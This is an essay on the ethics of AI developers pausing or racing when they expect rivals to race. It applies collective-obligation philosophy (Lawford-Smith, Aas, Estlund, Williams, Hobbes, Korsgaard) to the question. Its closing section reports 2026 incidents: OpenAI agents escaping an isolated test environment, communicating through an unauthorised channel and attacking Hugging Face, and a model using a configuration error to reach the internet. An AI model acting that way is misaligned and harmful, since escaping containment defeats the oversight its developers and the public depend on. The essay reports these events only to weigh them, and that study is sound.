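Lawford-Smith (2012), in *The Feasibility of Collectives' Actions*, asks what a group's obligation requires of its members when each expects the others not to do their part. In her example, the four members of a furniture removal company drop a piano in a stairwell and trap a child. The child will die unless they lift the piano soon, which takes all four of them. Since the company dropped the piano, the company ought to lift it.

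Kewa cannot have a duty to lift the piano, because he is unable to do it alone. He might have a duty to lift a share, larger or smaller according to his strength. But suppose he knows that the others are squeamish about children suffering, and expects them to run away. It would be pointless for him to stay behind and heave at one corner. Lawford-Smith concludes that his duty had a condition in it from the start. He ought to lift his share unless he reasonably believes that at least one of the others will not lift theirs. If S stands for lifting his share and B for having that belief, his duty is

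O(S or B),

where O again means "it ought to be that". He fails in this duty only if he neither lifts nor has the belief.

The word "unless" matters because if Kewa had to lift only *if* he reasonably believed the others would too, he could escape the duty by never forming a reasonable belief about them. On Lawford-Smith's wording, someone with no idea what the others will do has to act. By this standard, a developer that does not know its rivals' plans should pause, and it needs evidence that they are racing before it can do otherwise. OpenAI's framework has a similar default, while Anthropic's commitments to delay have the opposite one.

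What a member may plead also depends on how the individual contributions add up. Lawford-Smith distinguishes four kinds of case.

| Kind of case | With the piano | When a member need not contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Incremental good | Every push eases the child's suffering a little | Never |
| Joint necessity | All the members have to lift | When she reasonably believes that at least one other will not |
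| Threshold good | There are eight members, and any four can lift it | When she reasonably believes that enough others will |
| Threshold good with harm | There are eight members, and more than four would get in each other's way | When she reasonably believes that so many others will that her help would do harm |

Members have an unconditional duty to contribute only when the good is incremental. The rule for a threshold good seems to have a gap. If moving the piano takes four people and Kewa sees that only one other member will stay, he does not believe that enough others will help, so under the rule he has a duty to push even though it would be futile. Lawford-Smith rejects duties to make futile efforts in the original case, so she would presumably want an exemption here too.

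### Which kind of case a pause is

A pause in the running example is closest to joint necessity, because the risk falls to 2% only if both developers stop. The fit is imperfect because Kewa achieves nothing by pushing alone, whereas a developer that pauses alone raises the risk from 10% to 12% and so has a stronger reason not to act than Kewa does.

If a lone pause lowered the risk to 8%, however, pausing would be an incremental good. The first developer to stop would cut the risk from 10% to 8%, and the second would cut it to 2%. Each would then have a duty to pause whatever the other did, so neither could use the other's conduct as an excuse. Whether developers can excuse themselves this way therefore depends on how much a lone pause would lower the risk, which is an empirical question.

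If there are more than two developers, they may not all need to stop. Schwenkenbecher, in *The Possibility of Collective Moral Obligations*, calls a case strict joint necessity when success requires every available contributor, and wide joint necessity when there are more contributors than needed. For example, a population may become immune to a disease once about 90% of people are vaccinated, so one refusal does not prevent immunity. She denies that having more contributors than needed weakens each person's duty to contribute.

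A pause might work in the same way if two of five developers were years behind the rest, and either of those two could say that the leaders' pause would be enough without it. But Lawford-Smith considers a fifth removal man who passes the stairwell on his day off and sees four colleagues about to lift a load. They can manage without him, but perhaps he ought to help if that would make the load lighter for them. Similarly, if a developer joined a pause that would work without it, the leaders would no longer have to fear that it would catch up with them.

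A pause could even be a threshold good with harm, if safety research required one careful company to keep working with the most capable models while the rest stopped. Every company would probably nominate itself. But this exemption applies only to a member who has good reason to think that enough others are contributing, so no company could use it to justify racing while everyone else raced.

Even if rivals' racing makes a lone pause futile, a developer can still reduce the risk that its own models add through other safety measures, such as protecting them from theft, testing them before release and publishing the results. It therefore can't use its rivals' racing to excuse poor security. The exception is a measure that takes so long that it amounts to a pause.

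### What a developer has to believe, and do

Suppose that Tom, Mark and Jonno take hold of the piano and wait for Kewa at the fourth corner, but he refuses to believe that they will lift. Lawford-Smith thinks he fails in his duty, because his belief ignores the evidence. A developer would be acting like Kewa if it insisted that its rivals would never pause, even though they had published detailed offers to stop and let inspectors in. Companies also profit from believing that their rivals will race, which is a reason to check that belief more carefully.

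Schwenkenbecher demands more. On her view, people ought to do what is best given the evidence they could obtain, provided they have looked for it conscientiously. A developer that has never asked its rivals what would make them stop has not looked conscientiously. She adds that if the others seem unwilling and the problem is pressing, a conscientious person should try to win them over before giving up.

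Lawford-Smith counts persuading the others as part of a member's share. She compares the company's members to people who are jointly and severally liable for a debt, each of whom may have to pay all of it if the others default. Kewa can't lift the whole piano, but he can take responsibility for organising the lift and talking the others into it. Since shares depend on capacity, the developers with the most influence over the industry would have to do the most persuading. If Kewa still believes that his colleagues will run, he has a further duty, as an individual rather than as a member of the company, to look for other people to help him. The equivalent for a developer would be to ask governments to impose the pause that its rivals refuse.

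The members could also conspire. If all four agree not to lift, each has excellent evidence that the others will not, and so each has an exemption. Lawford-Smith accepts this result because she thinks the members are to blame for conspiring, but not for then failing to lift, which each would expect to be futile. Developers could produce the same evidence without a secret meeting. If each announces that it will never pause first, each announcement helps to justify the other developers' refusal to pause first.

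It seems too generous to blame the conspirators only for making the agreement. They are still standing beside the child, and any of them could propose calling the agreement off. By Lawford-Smith's own account, a member should try to persuade the others, and people who have just reached one agreement are well placed to reach another. Likewise, developers who have talked each other into racing have a duty to reopen the discussion while there is still time to stop.

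Lawford-Smith also accepts that a group can be to blame when none of its members is. Members who all do their duty would be guaranteed to fulfil the group's duty only if their own duties were unconditional, and then Kewa would have to push alone. If all four men wrongly but reasonably believe that the others will run, the company fails to save the child, but no individual has failed in his duty. Lawford-Smith thinks such cases are uncommon and that usually at least one member is to blame too.

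### Readiness to stop

A reasonable belief may still not be enough to excuse someone. Robert Goodin worried that badly motivated people could excuse one another, and Aas (2015), in *Distributing Collective Obligation*, illustrates this with a tow-truck company where nobody cares about the job. No one tows the cars they have agreed to tow, and no one checks whether the others would help. If each had to act only when the others did, none of them would be doing wrong.

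Aas thinks Lawford-Smith's rule has the right structure for this problem but is too strict about beliefs and too lenient about motives. He imagines the bodyguards of the Roman emperor Caligula, a monster they could kill only by acting together. The emperor's spies prevent them from conspiring, and a failed attempt would end horribly for whoever began it. Each guard thinks the others might join in, so he lacks the belief that would exempt him, and the rule requires him to strike. Aas finds this implausible, given the danger of starting alone.

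The one-in-six calculation supports him, because the confidence a developer needs depends on the risk if it pauses alone. Suppose that risk were 20% instead of 12%. Pausing would then be safer only if the rival were more than about 36% likely to pause. A developer that put that likelihood at 35% would be slightly safer racing, although it could hardly claim to believe that its rival would refuse to pause.

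Aas argues that the rule is too lenient about motives. He changes the story so that some of the guards are less decent than their comrades suppose and would falter if an attempt began. All the guards have the same beliefs and none acts, but only those who are ready to join in have done what they ought to. On his account, a member of a group with an obligation must be prepared to do their part if they become sufficiently certain that the others will do theirs.

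This account answers much of the mutual-excuse objection when applied to AI. Two developers may make the same forecast, train the same kinds of models and give the same reason for continuing. If the first would stop once it had good evidence that the second was stopping, but the second would take the lead if the first stopped, only the first has an excuse. Outsiders can't directly observe a developer's readiness to stop, but they can look for signs of it, such as a plan for halting a training run at short notice.

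Aas credits Goodin with noticing that readiness of the form "I will if you will" may not be enough. If two developers each promise to pause once the other has paused, both can keep their promises and still race forever, each waiting for the other. At least one must also be willing to stop once it learns that the other would follow. The two companies could solve this by setting a date for both to stop.

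### The German soldiers

Lawford-Smith holds that a group can do something only if its members can do their parts. She considers whether the German army could have overthrown Hitler. It had the weapons, the training and better access to him than most groups. But informants were everywhere, the penalty for treason was probably death, and every soldier had sworn a personal oath to Hitler. A soldier who began to plan a coup would soon have confided in the wrong person. She concludes that the soldiers could not do their parts "for all practical purposes", so the army was probably unable to overthrow Hitler and had no obligation to.

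She grants that a soldier could have tried, though it would have been very reckless, so she is using a looser idea of inability here than in her binary test of feasibility. If terrible consequences can count as inability, a company might hope that losing its place in the market counts too.

Stemplowska (2016) argues in *Feasibility* that how difficult an action is bears on its feasibility, but how costly it is does not. The distinction comes from Cohen. Taking a friend from Oxford to Heathrow on a bicycle is difficult, but not costly if you like the friend. Kissing a frog is easy, but costly because it is disgusting.

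The soldiers risked death if they were caught, and the informants made it very likely that a plot would fail before it had enough members. That likelihood of failure is enough to support Lawford-Smith's conclusion, even if the risk of death doesn't count. A company that pauses may lose customers, but no informant can stop it from halting its own training run. Even if extreme sacrifices do count, a company's bankruptcy is not much like a person's execution, because its staff can find other work and its investors knew that they could lose their money. If the company fears that losing its position would leave the industry to less careful firms, that is an argument about whether pausing does any good, and it should be judged on the evidence.

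Aas doubts that the army was as helpless as Lawford-Smith thinks. Perhaps the officers found it hard to signal their willingness to act partly because their code of honour forbade the lies they would have had to tell the secret police. If they could have given up that code, they could have found each other and acted. In that case, they may have had a duty to give it up, unless doing so was too dangerous or wrong for some other reason.

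AI companies treat their training plans as trade secrets, so each finds it hard to learn whether the others would stop. Competition law may also make private agreements between rivals risky. But a company can disclose more about its training and ask a government to set terms for everyone, and both steps take far less courage than the officers needed.

### Whether developers are a group with obligations

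All this assumes that there is a group whose obligation can be divided among its members. The removal company is such a group, but Lawford-Smith does not count an unorganised crowd as an agent, and she holds that a collective that does not exist cannot have obligations. If four strangers were passing in the stairwell, it would be good if they lifted the piano, but they would have no collective duty to do so. She cannot solve this by telling them to form a group, because nobody can form one alone. Each would need to believe that the others would join, so the same problem would arise again.

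AI developers are in the same position as the strangers, so on this view no group has failed when they all race. Individual companies may still have duties to work towards an organisation that could act. Schwenkenbecher points out a drawback of this view: nobody has the obligation to bring about the rescue itself. She reports that Lawford-Smith acknowledges this drawback and thinks the view is worth accepting despite it.

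Aas requires much less organisation. He borrows a case from Stephanie Collins, in which people on a beach can save a drowning swimmer only by forming a human chain. Collins thinks each of them must first take steps towards forming a group. Aas objects that if they are all too lazy to respond, no one could achieve anything by taking such steps, so it is hard to see why anyone would have a duty to take them. He thinks they already have a duty to save the swimmer together if each ought to be willing to help if the others will, and their willingness would probably lead to a rescue.

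He proposes three questions for deciding whether a group has an obligation. Are enough of its members able to become ready to act together? Do they have good enough reason to, or would something like sharks in the water make it too dangerous? If they were all ready, would the group be likely to act, or would something like the lack of a common language prevent it?

AI developers can easily pass the first test, because a company can decide to stop if the others stop. The second depends on whether a joint pause is worthwhile. In the running example it is, but Amodei would object that a real pause would delay the benefits of AI. Schwenkenbecher allows that a joint obligation can lapse when people reasonably disagree about which option is best, so this objection may be a better excuse than the others' racing. The third test is the hardest, since companies that were ready to stop might still be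 unable to check on each other. But Aas holds that members who ought to be ready to act must also be ready to help remove the obstacles to acting. For developers, that would include building a system of inspection.

Schwenkenbecher also defends obligations for unorganised people, though without treating them as a single agent. She describes a real accident in which passers-by lifted a burning car off a motorcyclist. In her view, none of them individually had a duty to lift the car, but they had one jointly, much as it takes two people to play a duet. To have that duty, they had to be jointly able to lift the car, meaning that compatible actions were open to them and that they could perform those actions as parts of a common effort.

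Schwenkenbecher contrasts two ways of reasoning. A passer-by can predict what the others will do and choose the best response, as each developer does in the one-in-six calculation. Or the passer-by can start from the best thing they could do together and work out her part in it, which Schwenkenbecher calls we-reasoning. A developer reasoning this way would start from the 2% risk and ask how to reach it. It should not just assume that its rival will do the same, because if it is wrong, it has raised the risk to 12%. The advantage of we-reasoning is that the developer looks for ways to make a joint pause possible before settling for the best response to a race.

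### Slice and Patch

Estlund (2020), in *Precis of Utopophobia*, describes two doctors, Slice and Patch, whose patient will die unless Slice cuts and Patch stitches. If Slice cuts and nobody stitches, the patient will die in agony instead of painlessly. Each doctor will go golfing whatever the other does. Slice should not cut, because no one will stitch, and Patch will then have nothing to stitch. Yet it seems wrong that the patient is left to die.

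Two developers that will both race whatever the other does are in the same position, since a lone pause makes things worse. Estlund finds three claims plausible that cannot all be true:

- it is morally wrong if the patient is left to die;
- if something is morally wrong, some agent had an obligation to act differently;
- neither doctor had an obligation to act differently.

Estlund keeps the first claim by allowing requirements that do not fall on any agent. In his terms, there is a plural requirement that Slice cuts and Patch stitches if three conditions hold: Slice must cut if Patch stitches, Patch must stitch if Slice cuts, and it ought to be the case that both happen. The third condition is necessary because the first two hold even while both doctors are playing golf. Estlund (2019) stresses in *The Puzzle of Plural Obligation* that the puzzle does not depend on high standards, because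 it arises for any theory on which justice makes demands of a society that is not itself an agent.

A joint pause fits the definition. If either developer pauses, the other ought to pause too, because that cuts the risk from 12% to 2%. It also ought to be the case that both pause. So the public can have a complaint about the race even if each company is right not to pause alone. But Estlund leaves the "ought" in the last condition undefined, and if a requirement applies to no agent, neither company has to act on it.

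Stemplowska gives up the first claim instead. On her account, a collective action is feasible only if some set of incentives would probably lead everyone to do their parts, and each person could know what to do, or at least that their part is needed. Three billion people would succeed if they all tried to touch their noses next Tuesday, but this isn't feasible because there is no way for all of them to know that they should. She also imagines two people in separate rooms who cannot communicate. Each has 1,000 numbered buttons, and they can save a life only by pressing the same number. She thinks it is not feasible for them to save it. It is also not feasible for Slice and Patch to save their patient if each has good reason to expect the other to be away and they have no means of contact. In that case neither doctor has failed in a duty to operate, though she would still condemn one who did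 not regret the death.

A joint pause is feasible by this standard if developers can talk to each other and verify that they are keeping their agreements. But some of them may still be in a similar position to the people with the buttons. Two companies might both intend to stop when their models become too dangerous, but have different levels of danger in mind. Each would then see the other racing past the point where it had meant to stop. They could avoid this by agreeing on a level in advance.

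Aas's account suggests another solution to Estlund's puzzle, which is to deny that both doctors are blameless. Each is going golfing whether or not the other attends to the patient, so neither is ready to operate. In a passage that Stemplowska quotes, Estlund argues that a duty to act if the other acts cannot explain what went wrong, because neither doctor acts and so neither violates it. But a duty to be ready applies before anyone acts, and both doctors violate it when they leave for the golf course.

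If both doctors were ready and neither could have known that the other was, there would be no such fault, and the death might be a misfortune for which nobody was to blame. Companies that compete for the same staff and customers can rarely claim to be so isolated. Developers in mutually hostile states may have a better claim, because their governments may hide the projects from each other and treat any contact as spying.

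## Whether the expected failure of a pause makes it permissible to keep racing

Suppose the careful developer is ready to stop, has tried to persuade its rivals, and still has good reason to expect them to race. It can then truthfully say that its pausing would not stop the race, but that is different from saying that racing is permissible. A pharmacist might know that if she refuses to sell a customer counterfeit pills, he will buy them next door. Few people would conclude that it is permissible for her to sell them.

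To get from futility to permission, the careful developer needs an argument like this:

1. If the careful developer pauses, its rivals will keep racing.
2. If its rivals keep racing, the total risk of catastrophe will be no lower if the developer pauses than if it races.
3. Nothing else the developer could do would make the total risk lower than racing does.
4. A developer's only duty concerning catastrophic risk is to make the total as low as it can.
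5. Therefore, the careful developer may race.

Premises 1 to 3 are forecasts, and they could all be true while the conclusion is false. Developers might have a duty not to build models that endanger the public, whatever anyone else builds. If so, the careful developer would do wrong by racing even if a pause achieved nothing. The argument therefore depends on premise 4, the total-risk premise, which rules out any such duty.

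The total-risk premise also implies more than most developers claim. In the running example, a lone pause raises the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 12%. If the developer's only duty is to minimise total risk, it is *obliged* to race, not just permitted to, and a company that paused for moral reasons would be acting wrongly. Anthropic claims much less when it says it cannot commit to pausing alone. Premise 3 is also false in the example, because a conditional pledge lowers the risk to 8.8%. A developer that accepts the total-risk premise but never offers such a pledge is not meeting its own standard.

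### The case for counting only the total

In *Utilitarianism*, Smart and Williams (1973) took opposite sides on the general question behind this premise. J. J. C. Smart defended act-utilitarianism, the view that the rightness of an action depends only on how good or bad its consequences are. He accused people who keep a generally useful rule, even when breaking it would do more good, of "rule worship". They may reply that everybody keeping the rule is better than nobody keeping it, but Smart thought this irrelevant, because some people may keep the rule while others do not. By the same reasoning, the benefits of a general pause are no argument for pausing alone.

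The premise is most appealing from the point of view of the people in danger. If the catastrophe would kill a million people, the two percentage points that a lone pause adds to the risk amount to 20,000 expected deaths. The victims would find little comfort in knowing that the careful developer had taken no part in the race. Smart thought that anyone who puts following a rule above preventing avoidable misery has to answer a charge of heartlessness.

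Even so, a utilitarian need not accept the total-risk premise as it stands. Smart counted every effect on welfare, but the premise covers only the risk of catastrophe and leaves out AI's other benefits and harms. Someone who rejects the premise also doesn't have to favour pausing whatever the consequences. Bernard Williams, who wrote the other half of the book, pointed out that one can deny that consequences alone determine what is right and still think that any rule has exceptions when the consequences of keeping it are awful enough. Developers could therefore have a real duty not to build dangerous models, even if an emergency could override it.

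### George the chemist

Williams tested the utilitarian view with the case of George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find work. His health is poor, and his wife's job, which supports the family, is hard on their small children. An older colleague can get him a post in a laboratory that studies chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons. The colleague replies that the research will continue anyway, and that if George refuses, the job will go to another young chemist who has no scruples and would probably pursue the work with more zeal.

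A utilitarian would say that George should obviously take the job, because his family would be better off and the weapons would probably advance more slowly. Williams thinks this answer is wrong and traces it to a doctrine of "negative responsibility", which holds that people are just as responsible for what they allow or fail to prevent as for what they do themselves. Under this doctrine, if George refuses, he is responsible for the other chemist's work.

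Williams objects that this treats the other chemist only as a link in a chain of causes, when he is a person with his own intentions. It also requires George to treat his opposition to these weapons as one satisfaction among many, and to give it up whenever someone else's zeal would make his refusal lead to a worse outcome. Williams calls this an attack on George's integrity, because it separates him from the commitments his actions are based on.

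An engineer who dislikes the race and receives an offer from a frontier developer is in almost the same position as George. The engineer may well hear that somebody less careful would otherwise take the job. The argument from integrity is harder to apply to the company, which has no life of its own to build around a conviction. It does have announced commitments that people relied on when they joined. But if it abandons those commitments, the main complaint is that it has let those people down, not that it has become estranged from itself.

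Some defenders of utilitarianism try to avoid the awkward answer by citing remoter effects, such as the example George would set. Williams doubts that this helps, since George has no public role and other chemists have probably made up their minds already. An AI developer does have a public role, and legislators and competitors study what it does, so its example could matter in a way that George's could not. Williams also complains that people demand less evidence for remoter effects when those effects support the answer they already find respectable. Developers should therefore demand as much evidence for predictions of the influence they will gain by staying at the frontier as for the prediction that a pause would inspire others to follow.

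### How much a rival's choice counts

Williams thinks people may sometimes have to do something terrible to prevent something worse. In his other case, Jim, a botanist travelling in South America, comes upon soldiers who are about to shoot twenty villagers. The captain offers to release the other nineteen if Jim shoots one. If Jim refuses, a soldier called Pedro will shoot them all. Williams thinks the utilitarian is probably right that Jim should shoot, though he doesn't think this is obvious. But even here he insists that if Pedro shoots the villagers, the killings are Pedro's act. If the captain told Jim "you leave me with no alternative", he would be lying, and so would a rival that blamed its racing on the careful developer's pause.

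Invented figures help show why Jim's case gives so little support to a developer that wants to race. Let *w* be the weight an agent should give to harm caused by someone else's free choice, relative to the same harm done by the agent. At 100%, the two count equally, as the doctrine of negative responsibility requires. If Jim shoots, he kills one person. If he refuses, Pedro kills twenty, which counts as 20 × *w* deaths. Shooting is therefore better if *w* is above 5%.

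Now suppose that when both developers race, each is responsible for half of the 10% risk, and that when the careful developer pauses, the rival is responsible for the whole 12%. Racing then counts as 5 + 5 × *w*, and pausing as 12 × *w*. The two are equal when *w* is five sevenths, or about 71%. Someone who gives the rival's choices half weight should therefore pause even though the total risk is higher, because pausing counts as 6 and racing as 7.5. Giving other people's choices half weight also implies that Jim should shoot.

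If a pause is merely futile, the case for racing is even weaker. Suppose the risk is 10% whether or not the careful developer pauses. Racing still counts as 5 + 5 × *w*, but pausing counts as only 10 × *w*, which is lower for any weight below 100%. So "my pausing would not stop the race" can justify racing only for someone who draws no distinction between causing a harm and failing to prevent one. Anyone else also needs to show that the pause would make things worse by a wide enough margin.

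The margin depends on how much danger the developer itself adds. If its models were responsible for only two of the ten percentage points, racing would be the better choice once *w* was above 50%, because 2 + 8 × *w* is then less than 12 × *w*. A developer with excellent safeguards therefore has a better case for continuing than one whose models are among the most dangerous.

There are good reasons not to set *w* very low. The careful developer can foresee what its rival will do, and the harm to the victims is the same whichever company causes it. But setting *w* at 100% would give reckless companies great power over careful ones. A rival could threaten to drop all its safeguards if anyone else paused, and if the threat was credible, the careful developer would have a duty to race. Williams would object to the whole calculation. He thinks that a person facing such a choice should try to understand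 their convictions, rather than discount them or add them to a sum. The figures still show that one can accept his tentative judgement about Jim without accepting the total-risk premise.

### Duties of conscience and duties of conduct

Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people need not act on a duty when others will not, but that they still have the duty. His "laws of nature" are rules of reason for living in peace, such as keeping promises. He wrote in chapter 15 that these laws always bind *in foro interno*, or in conscience, so people must always want them to take effect. They bind *in foro externo*, or in outward conduct, only where it is safe to follow them. A man who kept all his promises when nobody else did would "make himself a prey to others" and ruin himself.

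But Hobbes adds in the same passage that someone who has enough assurance that others will follow the laws, and still does not follow them, is seeking war rather than peace. Even without that assurance, he requires an "unfeigned and constant" endeavour. A developer that cannot trust its rivals may therefore keep training, but it must sincerely want a joint pause and be ready to stop, which Aas also requires.

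This excuse fits companies badly, because Hobbes's laws of nature are meant to keep the person who follows them alive. Losing a lead is not the same as dying, and most of the people whom the race endangers are not competing in it. Hobbes was also describing a condition in which no common power keeps people in awe. Two companies in the same country have a government that could force both to stop, so they have a way to get the assurance they lack. States have no such power above them, and Hobbes compared their rulers to gladiators with their weapons pointed at each other. His argument therefore gives more support to a government that fears a hostile state's AI programme than to a company that fears a competitor.

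Hobbes also wrote in chapter 14 that where nobody can enforce an agreement, a reasonable suspicion that the other side will not perform makes it void, but only if the suspicion comes from something that happened after the agreement. He reasoned that a danger that did not stop someone from making a promise does not excuse him from keeping it. Anthropic already had competitors when it made its original promise in 2023, so by this test it would need to point to something new about them. The test is only an analogy here, since Hobbes was writing about mutual agreements and Anthropic's promise was one-sided.

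### When wrongdoing changes what an act amounts to

So far we have considered only how the rival's conduct affects the consequences of a pause. Some Kantian philosophers argue that other people's wrongdoing can also change what kind of act someone is performing. In *The Right to Lie*, Korsgaard (1986) discusses Kant's notorious claim that one may not lie even to a murderer at the door who asks whether his intended victim is inside.

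Korsgaard finds that two versions of Kant's basic moral principle give different answers about lying to the murderer. The Formula of Universal Law forbids an action that would stop working if everyone in the same circumstances did it. It permits this lie because the murderer thinks you do not know what he is planning, so he would believe you even if everybody lied to murderers. The Formula of Humanity requires us to treat other people as able to reason and choose for themselves. It forbids every lie, because nobody can agree to a deception while it is deceiving them.

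Korsgaard proposes using the two formulas at different levels. The Formula of Humanity is an ideal to live up to in ordinary dealings. When living up to it would make someone "a tool of evil", it becomes a goal to work towards instead. The Formula of Universal Law still applies, as a minimum that no circumstances can override. She thinks this is better than saying that people may break the rules when the consequences are "very bad", because nobody can say how bad is bad enough, and slightly bad consequences may soon seem enough too. *Kantian Maxims and Lying* disputes her starting point, arguing that the Formula of Universal Law also forbids the lie.

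A careful developer might say that it is in the position of the person at the door, because its rival is exploiting its restraint. The comparison best supports measures directed at the rival, since the lie is directed at the murderer and frustrates his own deception. The developer could similarly refuse to share technical results with a rival that would misuse them, or keep its security arrangements secret. But a dangerous model endangers the public, and even if the rival's wrongdoing justifies acting against the rival, it does not justify endangering people who have not deceived or exploited anyone.

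The minimum standard also excludes one common reason for racing, which is to stay ahead so that a careful developer has the most capable models. If every developer that distrusted its rivals tried to stay ahead, the method would fail, because they cannot all be ahead. A plan only to keep pace might pass, since several companies can be level.

In *Compliance, Complicity, and the Nature of Nonideal Conditions*, Schapiro (2003) distinguishes transgression from subversion. Roughly, a transgressor breaks the rules of a shared practice but leaves the practice intact, while a subverter changes what it means for others to follow the rules, so that outwardly following them may amount to complicity.

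Suppose two developers agree to tell each other about dangerous abilities they find in their models, so that both can build safeguards. If one fails to report an ability, it has transgressed, but the other still has good reason to report what it finds. If the rival uses the reports to make its own models more dangerous, it has subverted the agreement, and the careful developer would be helping it by continuing to report. A rival that races while the careful developer pauses looks more like a transgressor, because the pause, even if it does no good, doesn't help the rival do wrong.

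On Kant's view, a person who tells the murderer the truth has no part in the murder, because people are not responsible for managing each other's conduct. Korsgaard thinks it would be grotesque to leave it at that, since a person of good character would lie to save the victim. Likewise, a developer whose pause let a reckless rival take the lead might deserve criticism for a bad decision, but it would not be an accomplice in what the rival then did.

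### Fair shares and taking up the slack

If the careful developer does its part and its rival does not, somebody has to decide who will deal with what the rival left undone. *Taking up the slack* (Miller 2013) discusses harms that many agents could avert together, each bearing a fair share of the responsibility. The dispute is about whether those who do their shares must do more when others don't do theirs.

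*Partial Compliance Theory*, by Kugelberg and Stemplowska, describes Peter Singer's example of ten children drowning in a pond while ten adults stand on the shore, each able to save them all. If nine adults walk away, must the tenth save one child or ten? Liam Murphy holds that duties to help people belong to the whole group, and that each member owes only what would be a fair share if everyone complied. David Miller argues that the nine are moral agents, unlike fallen trees, so they remain responsible for the children they abandoned. Neither would simply let the remaining children drown. Murphy allows that special emergencies may be exceptions, and Miller accepts that the tenth adult has a humanitarian duty to save them, though not a duty of justice.

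Kugelberg and Stemplowska find no good reason to fix the shares at the outset. If adults arrive at the pond one by one, there is no obvious moment to divide the work. And if one adult quickly rescues all ten children, the other nine can hardly still have a duty to save one each. Shares therefore have to change when others do more than expected, and it would be odd if they could not also change when others do less. On this view, the group's duty is divided again among whoever is left, as long as the burden on each remains reasonable.

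The tenth adult has a real complaint of unfairness, but the children have a greater one. *Fair shares and others responsibilities* (2008) argues that they should not have to suffer for other people's moral failings either, and that their suffering would be far worse. Anja Karnein also separates what people owe to those in need from how they stand towards others who share the duty. *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping* agrees that the tenth adult is treated unfairly and must still take up the slack. The adults who leave do wrong to the children, and they also wrong the person who has to do their work, by "burden dumping".

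Murphy's limit applies to duties to help people, but not to duties to avoid harming them. A person's duty not to murder does not weaken when others commit murder. If training a dangerous model without safeguards exposes the public to harm, a developer's duty not to train it is likewise not a share of a common task. In that case, the fair-share view does not support racing, and the only dispute is whether the developer must also do the work its rivals leave undone.

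Suppose five developers ought to fund a shared programme of safety tests costing $100 million, and two refuse to pay. On Murphy's view, the other three still owe $20 million each, which leaves the programme $40 million short. If the three instead split the full cost, each owes about $33 million and the tests go ahead. A wealthy developer could hardly call the extra $13 million unreasonable if the tests might prevent a catastrophe, though it would have a fair claim to recover the money from the two that refused.

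Kugelberg and Stemplowska set aside cases in which one person's compliance makes no difference because others do not comply. A lone pause may be such a case, and a developer cannot take up the slack by pausing on its rivals' behalf. It can take up slack in other work, such as testing and monitoring.

### Four verdicts on the careful developer

These arguments support four conclusions about the careful developer's obligations once it expects its rivals to race. The fourth can be combined with either the second or the third.

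| Verdict | When it holds | Training | Deployment | Candour about rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released | The developer's only duty is to lower the total risk, and nothing would lower it more than racing | May continue | May continue if this does not raise the total risk | May criticise rivals, but only for things it does not do itself |
| Bound as before | The duty not to endanger the public still applies, and a pause would be futile or only slightly harmful | Must stop | Must not release dangerous models | Should say that racing is wrong, whoever does it |
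| Bound to something different | A pause would make things much worse | May continue only as far as this prevents the greater harm | Must justify each release separately | Must explain why it is falling short of the ideal and what would make it stop |
| Bound to more | Rivals leave work undone that the developer can do at reasonable cost | Must do extra safety research | Must help to protect people from rivals' models as well as its own | Must publish evidence of dangers that rivals conceal |

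The first verdict has the weakest support because it depends on the total-risk premise. If a pause would be merely futile, the developer is still bound, unless it can defend the view that harm done by others counts fully against it. If a pause would clearly make a catastrophe much more likely, it is hard to insist on one, and the developer has a different duty. The running example, with a difference of two percentage points, falls between these cases, and reasonable people could disagree about it even if they accepted all the figures.

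A developer might need a frontier model to study how such models fail. This could justify training one under tight security, but it would not justify selling access to millions of customers. Even if the developer needs the revenue to pay for the research, it has to show that the research prevents more harm than the release causes, and that it could not raise the money in a safer way.

A developer's duty to be candid depends least on what rivals do. Even if Korsgaard is right that one may deceive a deceiver, the public has deceived nobody, so a rival's dishonesty does not permit the developer to mislead the public about its own models. A company that defends its racing by saying that others would do worse is also accusing those others, and it owes the public evidence for the accusation. In Korsgaard's view, even someone who rightly departs from an ideal has reason to regret it. For a company,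 this would mean saying openly that its conduct falls short of what developers ought to do.

A developer that is itself racing may seem poorly placed to criticize its rivals for racing. Kugelberg and Stemplowska describe a similar problem in which states that refuse to admit refugees want to force other states to admit them. The states applying the pressure may have no right to do so, but the others cannot simply resist, because they do have duties to the refugees. An AI company that demands restraint only from its competitors is open to the same complaint. It can avoid much of that complaint by asking for a rule that would bind it and its competitors from the same day. Its rivals could still call it a hypocrite for racing in the meantime, but that would not make their racing any less wrong.

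## How fixed rivals' conduct has proved

A developer that continues because its rivals will race anyway is relying on a forecast. Outsiders gained some evidence for checking that forecast in the second half of 2026, when several leading companies paused training, held back models or offered to let inspectors in. These events bear on what a careful developer should expect from its rivals and therefore on what it should do, but they don't change the rivals' own obligations.

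To be evidence that rivals respond to each other, a company's pause must be a response to another company holding back. A company that stops because its own model has escaped shows that it can stop, but not that it would stop because a competitor had.

| Date in 2026 | Who acted first | Who followed | What was binding | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | Over 1,000 employees of AI companies asked for ways to slow the industry | The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for pacing in September | Nothing | Faster progress and several accidents over the summer |
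| August | OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some training | No clear follower | Each company's own decision | Accidents involving their own models |
| 12 September | Anthropic promised access to outside evaluators | OpenAI made the same promise within hours | Public promises only | OpenAI was already discussing a slowdown |
| 20 September | OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days | No clear follower | OpenAI's own decision | One of its models had reached the internet |
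| 29 September | The White House published a safety accord | Six companies signed it | Nothing in law | Political pressure and good publicity |
| 22 November | OpenAI published training measurements and proposed common limits | No agreement yet | Nothing | Worry about its own models' progress |
| 30 November | Anthropic announced a six-week delay in training | No matching delay in the first days | Anthropic's own decision | Good publicity, or a natural gap between training runs |

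### Pauses that followed accidents

In July a large group of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) reports METR's finding that about 1,200 agents communicated through an unauthorised channel and about 700 took part in the attack. The Free Press Journal reported in August that OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, on its frontier models. In September another research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models.

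The September pause lasted 11 days. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI set teams of agents to break out of its research environments. The agents found ways to escape isolation, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October. In late September it also dropped plans to release the successor to its Astra model, which had done worse in safety tests, Exame reports, citing the *Wall Street Journal*. OpenAI had released Astra 6.2 by late November, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*, so the gap in its product line was short.

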